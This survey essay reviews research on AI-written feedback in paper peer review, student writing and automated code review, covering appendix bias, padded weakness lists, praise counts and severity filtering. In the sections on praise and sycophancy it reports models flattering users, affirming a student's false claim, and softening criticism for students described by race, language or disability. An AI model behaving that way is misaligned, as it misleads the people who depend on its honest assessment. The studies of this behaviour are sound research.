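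In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) traced the weaknesses listed in reviews to the pages they came from. They used a short prompt to ask two OpenAI models (GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol) and two Anthropic models (Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5) to review each paper in the style of the conference. On 200 submissions to ICLR 2027, 62 per cent of the weaknesses the models listed drew on the appendix, where authors put supporting details and optional experiments. For human reviews from ICLR 2021 to 2024, the figure was 8.4 per cent. Human reviewers concentrated on the first five pages, where a paper explains its aims and main idea, while the models almost never criticised the opening pages.

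The gap between 62 and 8.4 per cent overstates the difference in priorities. A weakness counted as related to the appendix if any of its evidence came from there, even if it concerned the paper's main claim. Only 14 per cent of the models' weaknesses came from the appendix alone, compared with 4 per cent for people. The papers the models reviewed also had appendices of at least 15 pages, while the minimum in the human sample was 10. An appendix can also contain a critical flaw, such as a mistake in the proof of the main theorem. But Ghosh and colleagues found that the models' criticisms of appendices mostly concerned fine statistical details and requests for more experiments, and rarely the core contribution.

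The bias is stronger in newer models. Less than 30 per cent of the weaknesses GPT-5 identified drew on the appendix, compared with roughly 60 to 70 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. In the human reviews of ICLR 2027 papers, the share was 27.6 per cent, up from 11.3 per cent a year earlier. Ghosh and colleagues attribute the rise to reviewers who use AI. The timing fits, but they have no direct evidence about individual reviews. If they are right, recent human reviews are becoming a poor standard for judging whether models weigh problems as people do.

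### Longer lists and harsher verdicts

Newer models also list more weaknesses and give harsher verdicts. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, on 183 randomly chosen ICLR 2027 submissions. The share of papers rated 3 or 4 out of 4 (the accepting half of the scale) was 52 percentage points lower with the newer model.

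To find out why, Guo removed the scores and recommendations from both models' reviews of 79 papers and had GPT-6.1 Sol rate each paper from the remaining text. It gave accepting scores to over a third of the papers based on the older model's criticisms, but to only 1 per cent based on the newer model's. Guo then had the reviews rewritten in neutral language that kept every technical point. The gap shrank from 35 to 24 percentage points, so harsh wording explains only part of it.

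The rewritten reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper for Opus 5.5 and 12 for Opus 4.6. Most of the additional weaknesses appear to be real. When GPT-6.1 Sol checked the lists against the text of 30 papers, it found support for 83 per cent of the weaknesses in the Opus 5.5 lists and 87 per cent of those in the Opus 4.6 lists.

Opus 5.5 may find more serious flaws, in which case its lower ratings are partly deserved. Alternatively, a long list of true but minor points may make a paper look worse than it is. Cutting both lists to the same number of weaknesses, keeping the most serious, would help distinguish these explanations.

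Ratings of prize-winning papers suggest that some models don't weigh a paper's flaws against its merits very well. GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gave a score of 1 or 2 in 34 of 40 reviews of award-winning papers they did not recognise. When Guo asked them to rank each paper against all submissions, they placed award winners about level with ordinary submissions. Opus 5.5 did only slightly better, giving award winners a median percentile of 51 and ordinary submissions 45.

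Opus 5.5 is better at ranking ordinary submissions. On 99 papers, its percentiles had a correlation of 0.44 with the average rating of two human reviewers, compared with 0.23 for a third reviewer's ratings. The sample is too small to be sure that the model is better than the third reviewer, but its rankings clearly reflect, to some extent, which papers have worse problems. Its threshold for acceptance may be wrong even where its ranking is reasonable.

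### Why minor issues grow

**Unfamiliar norms.** The CERN case and the 53 similar comments suggest that models apply general standards of good science without knowing what a subfield accepts. The complaints at AAAI-26 about shallow knowledge of particular fields suggest the same. This evidence comes from experts explaining individual mistakes. None of these studies tested the explanation by giving a model a field's norms and measuring whether it judged severity better.

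A referee who must recommend acceptance or rejection has to consider which flaws would change the recommendation. The AAAI-26 system was instructed not to make one, so it didn't have to identify those flaws. But requiring a verdict doesn't seem to be enough, since the models in Guo's study rated every paper and still wrote long lists. Guo also told the models that about 30 per cent of submissions are accepted and that they should rate accordingly, but Opus 5.5 gave only 12 per cent of the papers an accepting score. No one has yet tested whether a model would order its comments better if it first had to name the flaw on which its decision depends.

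Asking a model for a list of weaknesses encourages it to fill the list. Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez told the models to list strong and weak points and to be "as comprehensive as possible", wording taken from the process ICLR recommends to human reviewers. Kim and colleagues' prompt allowed an empty review, yet every AI review contained at least two comments. The prompt also required each comment to point out a major issue, so a model that included a small problem had no way to label it as small.

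This explanation has been partly tested. Kim and colleagues later built a benchmark that uses a model to judge whether each comment is correct, significant and well supported. Precision here is the share of comments that pass, and recall is the share of the best human comments that the AI reviewer also raised.

| Reviewer | Comments per paper | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, limit of five | 4.7 | 71% | 39% |
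| Claude Opus 4.7 in OpenAIReview, no limit | 18.6 | 58% | 41% |
| GPT-5.4, limit of five | 3.6 | 94% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4, limit of fifteen | 7.4 | 95% | 42% |

With Opus 4.7, OpenAIReview wrote four times as many comments as the other system but raised hardly any more of the points that experts had valued in the human reviews. However, the two systems differ in more than length. The two GPT-5.4 rows are a cleaner comparison, and there the longer list was just as precise and caught many more of the important points. A higher limit on comments therefore doesn't have to fill a review with trivia, at least when the model stops well short of that limit.

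The precision figures depend on how well the judge rates significance. When Claude Opus 4.7 was checked as a judge, its significance ratings matched the experts' 57 per cent of the time, nearly as often as two experts agree with each other. But Kim and colleagues also list leniency towards technically detailed comments among the errors of such judges, so a judge could overrate a detailed comment on a small matter, which is the kind of comment the test is meant to catch.

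**Reading everything equally closely.** Unlike people, models don't run out of time before they reach the end of a long appendix. Ghosh and colleagues tested whether it matters how a model receives a paper, using a web chat, a coding agent, a PDF sent directly to the model and plain text. In all four cases, more than half of the weaknesses GPT-6 Astra listed drew on the appendix, so the software around the model is not the main cause of this focus on appendices. Opus 5.5 still found a median of 27 weaknesses when Guo removed the appendices, so a long list doesn't require a long appendix.

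### Serious flaws that people miss

An AI reviewer that exaggerates small problems may also notice a serious one that every human reviewer missed. In Kim and colleagues' study, 26 per cent of the AI comments had no counterpart in any human review of the paper, and experts rated 48 per cent of these as correct, significant and well supported. So about one in eight AI comments was a good and important point that no human reviewer had made.

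Some of these points took work that referees rarely have time for. One paper proposed a neural-network method for calculating how electrons behave. GPT-5.2 compared the formula in the text with the algorithm and the authors' code, and showed that a reader could not tell which version the authors had run. The formula was the paper's central contribution, and no other reviewer, human or AI, had raised the problem. The expert who assessed the comment was impressed, and admitted that they don't regularly check code because it takes too long.

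*Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) reports a similar division of labour on 72 data-analysis projects by graduate students. Claude agents caught programming errors and invalid statistical inference, which can each ruin an analysis and which the human reviewers often overlooked. They were worse at interpreting the statistics and at criticism that required knowledge of the subject. The human reviewers were fellow students, so experts might have missed less. The agents' success at catching serious errors is consistent with the higher critical recall that Phan Phuoc Loc and colleagues found for one AI system.

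In the AAAI-26 survey, 47 per cent of the reviewers who responded agreed that the AI review had found concerns a human would have had difficulty catching, and 49 per cent agreed that it had overlooked points a human would probably have caught. Only 14 per cent said that it had changed their evaluation or interpretation of the paper. Some reviewers may have already reached the same view. Some of the concerns may have been hard to find but unimportant, and others may have been serious but missed in a long review. Showing reviewers the same findings with the most serious one first would reveal how much the order affected their evaluations.

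## Feedback to students: the essential point and the praise around it

A teacher has to choose problems that the student can do something about, whereas a referee can tell a scientist everything that is wrong with a paper. *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing* scored feedback on how well it made this choice. The study used a 2023 version of ChatGPT, so its results are out of date, but its scoring method is still useful because later comparisons have mostly measured other things.

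### Scoring the choice of problem

Students in 26 Southern California classrooms, in grades 6 to 12, read four historical sources and wrote an essay on why either the Montgomery bus boycott or the Delano grape strike succeeded. Sixteen teachers, writing researchers and graduate students commented on the essays. Twelve of them had taught writing for more than 15 years. All attended a three-hour training session and spent about 20 to 25 minutes on each essay.

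The researchers then gave 200 of the essays to ChatGPT, running on GPT-3.5, and told it to act as a secondary school teacher. They asked it for two or three pieces of specific, actionable feedback on what the student had done well and could improve, in "a friendly and encouraging tone". Two essays were too short for ChatGPT to comment on, which left 198.

Trained coders scored all the feedback from 1 to 5 on five criteria. For "prioritization of essential features", feedback earns a 5 if every comment addresses the most appropriate thing for the student to work on next. A 3 means an even mix of essential and inessential comments. A 1 means the comments are too difficult for the student or mention nothing essential.

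| Criterion | Human average | ChatGPT average | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refers to the criteria for this kind of essay | 3.40 | 3.64 | −0.22 |
| Gives clear directions for improvement | 3.65 | 3.27 | 0.41 |
| Is accurate | 4.55 | 4.00 | 0.61 |
| Prioritises essential features | 3.92 | 3.09 | 0.82 |
| Has a supportive tone | 4.28 | 4.02 | 0.32 |

The effect size d is the difference between the two averages in standard deviations, and a positive d means the human reviewers scored higher. Their lead was widest on prioritisation, where d was 0.82, which is large by the usual convention. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random piece of human feedback would score higher on prioritisation than a random piece from ChatGPT about 72 per cent of the time. The researchers suggest that the difference between a 3 and a 4 may not matter in some classrooms. But a 3 means that about half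 the advice isn't what the student should work on next, and inexperienced writers are bad at telling which half.

The gap was widest on the weakest essays, where the human reviewers averaged 4.44 and ChatGPT 2.98. It was narrower on average essays (3.79 and 3.22) and wide again on the strongest (3.84 and 2.69). According to The Hechinger Report, ChatGPT struggled to find ideas for students who had already met the assignment's goals, while a human reviewer might suggest that they address a counterargument. That advice would not be essential for an essay with no clear claim.

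Unequal instructions may explain part of the gap. The researchers asked the human reviewers to concentrate on whatever would help the student grow most as a writer, but they didn't ask ChatGPT to prioritise the most important problems. They acknowledge that a better prompt could have specified which parts of the writing were priorities. ChatGPT also wrote more, and the coders usually gave lower scores to good advice that came with padding. The coders could usually recognise ChatGPT's style too, so they may have unintentionally favoured one side.

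Feedback can score high on this criterion whether it opens or ends with the essential point, so a high score doesn't mean that the worst problem came first. Pairs of coders applied the criterion consistently, giving the same feedback the same prioritisation score 81 per cent of the time (kappa = 0.76). Rashkin and colleagues' raters agreed much less about which problem in a short story was the biggest. The coders had practised together and agreed on model examples for each score, which probably explains much of the difference.

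### Newer models on other scales

Later comparisons have used different scales, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether the gap has closed. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared nine teaching assistants with o1, a model OpenAI released in December 2024. The assistants and the model commented on 90 answers in which introductory programming students explained in plain English what short pieces of code do.

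Three researchers rated the comments without knowing who had written them, giving up to 2 points on each of five criteria. One criterion is close to prioritisation. A comment earns 2 points for clearly stating a critical error, 1 for being vague or focusing on a less serious problem, and 0 for missing the key issue. Across all five criteria, o1 averaged 8.5 out of 10 and the assistants averaged 7.9, although two of the nine assistants scored higher than o1.

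The total is weak evidence of how well o1 chose problems, since it also covers tone and whether the comment gave away the answer. Length may have helped o1, whose comments averaged 61 words. Seven of the nine assistants averaged fewer than 40, though the best averaged 65. Picking the main problem is also easier in a short answer than in an essay, especially since o1 and the assistants both had examples of correct answers.

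The evidence on essays is less favourable, but it comes from older models. Cengiz and Yigitoglu Aptoula (2025), in *Comparing AI and human feedback at higher education*, had GPT-4o and three teachers comment on 117 paragraphs and essays by Turkish learners of English. The model made 68 per cent of the teachers' points about mechanics (spelling, punctuation and capital letters) and 65 per cent of those about grammar. It made only 23 per cent of their points about content and the same share of those about organisation.

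This suggests that the model catches lower-order problems and misses higher-order ones, but two teachers would probably also disagree more about content than about spelling. In Kim and colleagues' study of peer review, one human referee raised only 26 per cent of another's criticisms. Without a second teacher's comments on the same essays, it is hard to say whether 23 per cent is unusually low.

*From Sentence-Corrections to Deeper Dialogue*, by Mah, Tan and colleagues, compared models with 12 expert teachers. Here too, the models mostly corrected sentences, while the teachers commented on several levels of the writing.

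Current models would probably do better, since models from late 2025 already made a larger share of significant comments on research papers than the human referees did. But those referees were writing for scientists. A twelve-year-old may not yet be able to fix the most significant flaw, and the 2023 version of ChatGPT trailed teachers most on the weakest essays. Newer models may have caught up in recognising what matters but not in judging what a particular student can do next.

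### How many points a student can use

Education researchers widely warn against giving too much feedback at once. Chen and colleagues cite a review by Shute (2008), which concluded that overly long or complex feedback can overwhelm students. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, describe Mandouit and Hattie's related idea that students act on feedback only if the likely improvement seems worth the effort, time and emotional risk.

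Neither idea specifies how many comments to make, and the number varies widely in practice. The researchers who tested ChatGPT on history essays asked for two or three points. GPT-4o averaged 17 comments on each of the Turkish learners' texts, and the teachers averaged 15. *From Crafting Text to Crafting Thought* (2026) describes a writing tool prompted to raise at most four higher-order concerns, "the most urgent ones to fix", in comments of under 700 characters each.

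A limit on the number of comments is crude because some comments take much more work than others. A student can correct fifteen misspellings in a few minutes but might need an afternoon to find evidence for one claim. A limit of two or three therefore makes more sense for comments that require rethinking than for all comments.

A model can also overload a student by rewriting their work. CASS's *When Less is More*, a Lancaster University post by an English teacher who worked in South Korea, describes learners who paste a diary entry into ChatGPT and ask for corrections. They get back a fluent rewrite that mixes corrections with changes of style. The new version may be better, but the learner can't easily tell which changes corrected errors and which only made the writing sound more native.

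Students have mixed views about the quantity of AI feedback. Those in *Writing With Machines and Peers* (2025) valued how much feedback AI could give in a short time but occasionally found it too long. In *Student Evaluation of Repeated AI Feedback Across a Semester of Writing*, Karjus, Leoste and Õun (2026) analysed 2,988 appraisals by 283 Estonian students. Most were positive, but about a tenth of the students thought the AI unhelpful, more so towards the end of the semester. Such appraisals are weak evidence about whether AI prioritises the right problems, because a student who hasn't noticed the worst problem in an essay can't complain that the feedback left it out.

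### How often models praise

Agostini and Picasso (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models' Educational Feedback in Higher Education*, found praise in every piece of feedback they examined. Trainee teachers at the University of Trento, working in 35 groups, had two and a half hours to redesign a lesson that had failed. Seven models available in September 2024 assessed each plan, and GPT-4o then coded the assessments. The table shows how many of each model's 35 assessments contained each kind of comment.

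| Model | Praise | Correction of errors | Criticism of content | Criticism of approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 | 0 | 8 | 26 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 35 | 0 | 5 | 30 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 35 | 3 | 22 | 28 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 35 | 5 | 22 | 30 |
| Qwen2 72B | 35 | 5 | 30 | 28 |
| Mistral Large | 35 | 5 | 30 | 33 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 35 | 5 | 30 | 35 |

The first two columns alone understate how much the models criticised, because "errors" here mostly means slips of form or grammar. Every model criticised the approach of at least 26 of the 35 plans. The categories also overlap. Agostini and Picasso use the same remark, that a group could have structured a classroom debate better, as an example of both criticism of content and criticism of approach.

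In their prompt, they asked for an impartial assessment, with a score and a comment for each criterion in a rubric, but not for praise. A comment that explains a high score will naturally be positive, so some praise was almost inevitable unless a plan was bad in every respect. The counts don't show whether the plans deserved the praise, how long it was, or whether it came before the main criticism.

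Herklotz and colleagues measured how often AI feedback included praise and how much of the text the praise took up. Seventy students at the University of Munich took a mock statistics exam and received feedback from GPT-4, which was instructed to use "positive, motivating language". The researchers coded 276 pieces of feedback on four questions. Personal remarks such as "Good job!" appeared in 68 per cent of them but made up only 3 per cent of the text, equivalent to 12 characters in a 400-character reply.

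Students with full marks received this kind of praise far more often than students with no marks, so much of it was probably deserved. It was also usually too short to hide any criticism. One student listed the mean and the median as measures of central tendency but left out the mode. The reply first called the answer almost correct but incomplete, then named the mode, and included "Good work" in its last sentence. Exam questions with an official answer are an easy case, however, because the model can use that answer to identify exactly what the student got wrong.

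### Praise that is deserved, delays the point or replaces it

Simply counting compliments groups together praise that has very different effects. One reviewer of the sleep summary praised its "good-sized sample", which is fair for a survey of 400 students. If the reviewer says next that the recommendation doesn't follow from the survey, the praise has only taken the student a few seconds to read. If that criticism comes after four more compliments, the student may have stopped reading carefully. If the review never mentions the recommendation, the praise has replaced the most important criticism.

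*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) measures deserved and undeserved praise most directly. It scores how much a model praises someone and subtracts the amount their contribution warrants. Any amount above zero is excess. The warranted amount depends on how the contribution compares with what would be expected of that person, so warm praise for solving a simple sum is appropriate for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer.

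By this measure, excess praise appeared in 12.0 per cent of replies from Claude Sonnet 4.6, 15.1 per cent from GPT-5.4, 29.0 per cent from Qwen3 30B and 32.3 per cent from DeepSeek V4 Flash. The rate varied widely by subject. Claude's was 0.3 per cent on chemistry questions and 41.9 per cent on moral reasoning. In one reply, Claude called a shallow moral argument from a user presented as a therapist "thoughtful and well-reasoned".

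Essays, like moral questions, have no answer key, so the rate for essay feedback is probably closer to the rate for moral reasoning than to the rate for chemistry. But the score adds up the praise in every sentence, so a long reply can exceed the threshold with several mild compliments. The threshold is also debatable, since two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years' experience, agreed only moderately with the researchers about which replies praised too much (average kappa = 0.45).

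Both people and AI can delay the main point by praising first, even when the praise is deserved. One history student wrote about the bus boycott without citing evidence from the sources. The human reviewer wrote 68 words of praise, including a long quotation from the essay, before asking for evidence, and ChatGPT wrote 49 words of praise before asking for more specific examples.

The longer opening was arguably more useful. The human reviewer quoted the student's claim, called it strong and then asked for evidence, so the praise showed the student where to add it. ChatGPT praised the background and the list of leaders, asked for examples, and then suggested discussing the boycott's influence beyond Montgomery, which has little to do with why the boycott succeeded. Both replies also take less than a minute to read, so the delay matters less than it would in a review with 20 comments.

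The human reviewer ended by telling the student to keep practising, which put the criticism between two compliments. Teachers often recommend this arrangement, but the study can't show whether it works. The researchers had encouraged both the human reviewers and ChatGPT to include praise, so the study had no feedback without praise for comparison.

In another history essay, ChatGPT praised a claim that needed correcting. The student wrote that Rosa Parks handed out flyers urging people to stop using the buses. The human reviewer called the claim interesting but asked the student to check the source again, because the flyers probably came from Jo Ann Robinson and her students. ChatGPT wrote "Great start!", repeated the claim as if it were true, and asked what was on the flyers. A student who answered that question would add detail to a false claim.

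ChatGPT had the sources but probably didn't notice the mistake, so a harsher tone wouldn't have helped. Chen and colleagues describe a reviewer who focused on a minor issue instead. The assignment was to say what a function does as a whole (it prints two numbers in order), but the student explained it line by line. One comment began "Super close!" and then questioned the student's use of the word "input". The raters gave it 0 out of 2 for identifying the problem. Another reviewer said what the student had understood, asked for a summary of the overall effect, and got full marks.

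The most useful figure would be the share of replies that praise the work without mentioning its worst problem. Chen and colleagues' rubric scores praise and the identification of problems separately, so a researcher could come close to this figure by counting the comments that acknowledge something correct but get no points for identifying a problem.

### The case for praise

Students can learn from praise which parts of their work to keep. Chen and colleagues have noticed that students who learn only that an answer is wrong sometimes change the parts that were right and move further from the solution. Praise can prevent this if it identifies the correct parts, which a general comment like "Good job" doesn't do.

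Praise may also keep students working. *Comparing the Quality of Human and ChatGPT Feedback on Students' Writing* cites an experiment by Motz and colleagues (2021), in which occasional messages praising students for handing in an assignment improved later submission rates and course performance. The messages praised something simple that the students had actually done, and they did not include criticism.

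Trials of AI feedback have also found effects on motivation, but they don't separate the effect of praise from that of the rest of the reply. Chen and colleagues summarise a trial by Meyer and colleagues (2024) that compared feedback from GPT-3.5 with a general instruction to revise, in 459 secondary school students learning English. The feedback raised motivation for future writing tasks (d = 0.36) and positive emotions (d = 0.34) more than it improved the revised essays (d = 0.19). On a new essay, the difference was 0.13, too small to distinguish from chance. More motivated students may improve over a longer period, but a trial with one follow-up essay can't show that.

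The kind of praise seems to matter. Vennemeyer and colleagues summarise psychological research that links praise for how someone worked to greater persistence, and praise for the person ("You are brilliant") to self-worth that depends on success. Herklotz and colleagues cite Hattie and Timperley's argument that personal praise seldom helps because it draws attention away from the task. Students in one study rated personal feedback as the least useful kind, but another study found that students still want praise to keep them motivated.

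All this supports saying briefly and specifically what works in an essay, then promptly raising the main problem. It offers little support for opening every reply with several general compliments, and none for leaving out a serious problem to protect the student's feelings.

### Softening criticism to please

Models sometimes adjust their replies to suit the person asking, which is called sycophancy. *Check My Work?* (2025) tested for this by simulating how students might phrase questions to a model. The phrasing substantially changed the accuracy of the answers, in a pattern consistent with sycophancy, and more capable models tended to be less affected. But the experiment measured whether models answered correctly, not whether they still named the main problem in a student's work.

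A model that leaves out a criticism may be trying to please the writer, or it may have missed the problem. In the StoryFeedback tests, for example, models called damaged stories "perfect as-is" even though nothing suggested that the writer wanted praise, so they may have missed the damage. Researchers could test which explanation applies by giving a model the same flawed essay with and without a note saying that the writer is proud of it. If the model mentions the worst problem only when there is no note, it was able to find the problem and the note led it to leave the criticism out.

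Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, ran a similar comparison that varied the description of the student. They asked four models, none newer than 2024, to comment on 600 essays by eighth-graders. Some prompts gave no information about the student, while others added one sentence saying, for example, that the student was Black, was learning English or had a learning disability.

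The models often gave identical essays more praise and less substantive criticism when the student was described by race, language or disability. Tan and colleagues note that researchers have seen the same pattern in teachers, some of whom withhold criticism from minority students for fear of appearing racist. A student who receives such feedback may feel encouraged but has less guidance for revising the essay.

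Tan and colleagues identified these changes by comparing which words the models used most in each condition and then reading examples. This shows a shift in emphasis, but not how often a model stopped mentioning an essay's worst problem. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the prompt gave only a name associated with a particular group. Teachers can reduce the risk by leaving a student's background out of the prompt, but some of those details, such as the student's level of English, might help the model judge what the student can fix next.

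## Code review tools: volume, filters and severity labels

A student usually asks for feedback on one essay at a time, while many software teams run a tool that reviews every pull request (a set of proposed changes to a program). Nobody tells the tool what to look for in a particular change, so its makers must decide in advance how many comments it may post and how it should mark the serious ones.

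### From a code change to a list of comments

Anthropic's *Code Review* documentation describes a typical sequence. Several copies of a model read the change and the surrounding code at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem. A checking step compares their findings with how the code behaves and discards false alarms. The tool then removes duplicates, ranks the remaining findings by severity and posts each one next to the line it concerns.

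A serious bug can be lost at any of these steps. The model may never find it, often because the code that would reveal it lies outside the changed lines. Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Practical Defect-Focused Automated Code Review*, tested a tool at the video company Kuaishou on faults that had cost the company money. The model identified 24 per cent of the faults when given only the changed lines, and 37 per cent when also given the code showing how the program used the variables in those lines.

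*iCodeReviewer* (Peng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes a model-based security reviewer with 38 specialised checks that runs only those that fit the code. For example, a function that never reserves memory doesn't trigger the check for memory leaks. This reduces false alarms, but a dangerous bug that none of the 38 checks covers is unlikely to appear in the review.

In one of their examples, a function copies data into memory and saves it to a file. It uses two pointers without checking that they are valid, and if the save fails, it returns without releasing the memory. iCodeReviewer reported all three problems. CodeReviewer, the older model that Sun and colleagues used to simulate edits, produced only the comment "Please remove this blank line."

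The checking step can discard real bugs along with false ones, and so can merging. Lu and colleagues' tool runs three reviewers and drops any comment that only one of them made. This removes many chance errors, but also any bug hard enough for two of the three to miss.

Grouping carries a smaller risk. GitHub announced in May 2026 that Copilot, its AI reviewer, would group similar comments, so that it suggests a better variable name once instead of at every occurrence. That makes sense for names, but if the same safety check is missing in five places and only one of them handles payments, the programmer needs to know which to fix first.

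The way a tool displays its findings can also hide their ranking. Anthropic's tool ranks its findings by severity, but a programmer scrolling through the change sees them in file order and has to open a separate page to see them ranked. If the programmer uploads new code while a review is running, findings about lines that no longer exist move to a section headed "Additional findings", where a serious bug is easy to overlook.

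### What a strict filter costs

Lu and colleagues measured how many serious bugs such filters remove. They took 45 faults from Kuaishou's records, traced each to the change that introduced it, and ran their tool on the code as it stood at the time. Because these faults had caused losses, the test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of which bugs matter.

Their main measure, Key Bug Inclusion, is the percentage of the faults that the tool's comments identify:

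Key Bug Inclusion = faults identified / all faults × 100

The false alarm rate is the percentage of a change's comments that are unrelated to the recorded fault, averaged over all changes. A correct comment about a different bug counts as a false alarm, so a rate of 90 per cent doesn't mean 90 per cent of the comments are wrong.

The model gives each of its comments three scores from 1 to 7, for whether the point is more than a nitpick, whether the problem is real, and how severe it is. The tool discards comments with 4 or less on either of the first two scores, then sorts the rest by severity and keeps the top few. In the full version, three reviewers do this separately, a further step merges their comments, and a validator scores the merged comments again. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024.

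| Comments kept | Key Bug Inclusion | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer, all comments | 37.04% | 94.36% |
| After removing nitpicks and fake problems | 33.33% | 92.03% |
| Ten most severe | 32.59% | 91.13% |
| Five most severe | 25.93% | 90.15% |
| Three most severe | 17.78% | 90.00% |
| Three reviewers, merged | 31.11% | 87.81% |
| Three reviewers, merged and validated | 20.00% | 75.37% |

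Removing nitpicks and fake problems only slightly reduced the average number of faults identified, from about 17 to 15. Cutting the list by severity removed many more, leaving only 8 of those 15 when the tool kept three comments. The model had found the other seven and classified them as real, but had ranked other comments above them.

The false alarm rate hardly changed as the lists got shorter, which makes the filter look less useful than it was. If the tool comments on a change but misses the fault, the rate for that change is 100 per cent whether it posts three comments or thirty. The rate therefore leaves out most of the time a programmer saves by reading a shorter list.

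Validation cut the number of faults identified from 14 to 9. The published rates imply that the tool posted only irrelevant comments on 30 changes before validation and 30 after. The false alarm rate fell because the tool made fewer irrelevant comments on changes where it identified the fault, and because the number of changes on which it posted nothing rose from one to six.

Every change in this test contained a costly fault, yet a tool that made no comments on a change was counted as raising no false alarms. The version using the smaller Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest false alarm rate in the main comparison, 37 per cent, but it made no comments on 28 of the 45 changes and identified one fault. A fairer test would include changes without faults, where making no comment is the right response.

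A strict filter doesn't have to lose this many bugs. The 70B model identified 9 faults before validation, but only 1 was left after it validated its own comments. When the 405B model validated them instead, 8 were left and the false alarm rate fell from 84 to 56 per cent. The numbers are small, and the 405B model did worse when it validated its own reviews. Still, the results suggest that teams with a limited budget should spend it on the model that validates the comments.

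Giving the checker more comments to read can make it drop more of the faults that reviewers found. In a set-up that showed the model more of the surrounding code, the merged reviews identified 16 faults when each reviewer could submit ten comments, and 14 when each could submit five. After validation, 6 were left from the longer lists and 9 from the shorter ones. Lu and colleagues think the longer lists came close to the limit on how much text the model could take in. Current models can take in far more, so this problem may no longer occur.

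### Ranking everything or asking only for bugs

A code review tool can prompt a model for every kind of comment and rank the results, or prompt it only for serious bugs. Qodo, which sells such a tool, tried both. According to Qodo's *Effective AI code suggestions*, the company originally prompted the model for up to five suggestions in order of severity, with critical bugs and security flaws ahead of style. The model kept filling the list with points about naming, documentation and minor restructuring, and sometimes classed them as major concerns. Telling it not to suggest documentation improvements didn't help. Neither did importance scores, which weren't accurate enough to separate critical bugs from optional improvements.

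Qodo then asked the model for only major problems and bugs, and allowed it to return an empty list. Qodo reports that the rate at which developers accepted suggestions rose by 50 per cent, and the share of pull requests in which they applied at least one suggestion rose by 11 per cent.

The vendor published these figures itself, without sample sizes, and the larger one is the weaker evidence because an acceptance rate can rise when the tool simply makes fewer suggestions. Suppose a developer accepts one suggestion in three. If the tool stops making one of the two that the developer ignores, the acceptance rate rises from a third to a half, an increase of 50 per cent, but the developer fixes no more problems than before.

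Removing suggestions can't by itself raise the share of pull requests with at least one applied suggestion, so the 11 per cent increase must have another cause. The narrower prompt may have produced better suggestions, developers may have read the shorter lists more carefully, or something else about the tool or its users may have changed at the same time. Neither figure shows how many serious bugs the tool missed.

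Some independent studies have used narrow prompts, but without comparing them with a broad prompt. *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (Ramesh, Bose and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt that limits comments to significant concerns. Nine developers used the tool for fifteen days. When asked what was wrong with its unsatisfactory reviews, three said the reviews focused on irrelevant areas, and four said the reviews sometimes just explained the code. But the models were small and are now old. Yang and colleagues asked models only for security failures in their test, and the best current models found most of the known flaws without writing long lists.

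The main drawback of the narrow prompt is that a model told to report only major bugs leaves no record of the ones it detected but classed as too minor to report. When a tool asks for every comment and then filters them, its makers can count the serious bugs among the discarded comments, as Lu and colleagues did.

Qodo now uses separate prompts for serious bugs and for each company's own coding rules, so style comments and bugs no longer share the same five slots. Teams that use Anthropic's tool can get a similar effect by giving it a written instruction to post at most five nits and only a count of the rest. This cap works only if the tool doesn't mistake a serious bug for a nit.

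### What the comments consist of

For CR-Bench-v2, Pereira and colleagues had model judges sort comments on 174 code changes, each with one known bug, into three groups. A bug hit identifies the known bug, a valid suggestion makes some other reasonable point, and noise is wrong, irrelevant or impossible to act on. The table shows scores, averaged over three judges, for the commercial tool Gemini Code Assist and four models that criticised and revised their own reviews. "Useful" means a bug hit or a valid suggestion.

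| System | Known bugs found | Comments judged useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 33.7% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.0% | 89.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 21.6% | 68.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 13.4% | 61.2% |
| Gemini Code Assist | 8.1% | 78.0% |

A code review tool can make mostly useful comments and still miss most bugs. More than three quarters of Gemini Code Assist's comments were useful, but it found only about 14 of the 174 bugs. A team that judged the tool by reading a sample of its comments would probably be satisfied with it.

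GPT-5.2 wrote roughly 1,600 comments, or about nine per change. In two thirds of the changes, none of the comments identified the known bug, though a programmer could have agreed with most of them. GPT-5.2 is about a year old, and the scores in Yang and colleagues' test suggest that newer models would find more of these bugs.

One of the changes, to the web framework Django, could make the program crash when someone deleted a database index. A comment on that change warned about compatibility with versions of Python older than 2.7, and an expert labelled the comment noise.

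In other cases, valid suggestions are much harder to tell from noise. One judge rated 97.5 per cent of GPT-5-mini's comments useful and another only 41.7 per cent. The judges were to label comments as noise only if they were really annoying or unhelpful, so each judge had to decide how much nitpicking to tolerate. Three experienced developers who labelled 60 comments also disagreed often, with agreement between pairs ranging from 48 to 75 per cent. The judges agreed more closely on the share of known bugs GPT-5-mini had found, with estimates from 28 to 37 per cent.

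*SWE-PRBench* (2026) divides comments differently, into ones that match a human reviewer's comment, ones that are plausible but that no human made, and ones that are fabricated. This separates invented problems from real ones but doesn't show how serious the real ones are. A plausible comment could be about a spelling mistake or a security hole that every human missed.

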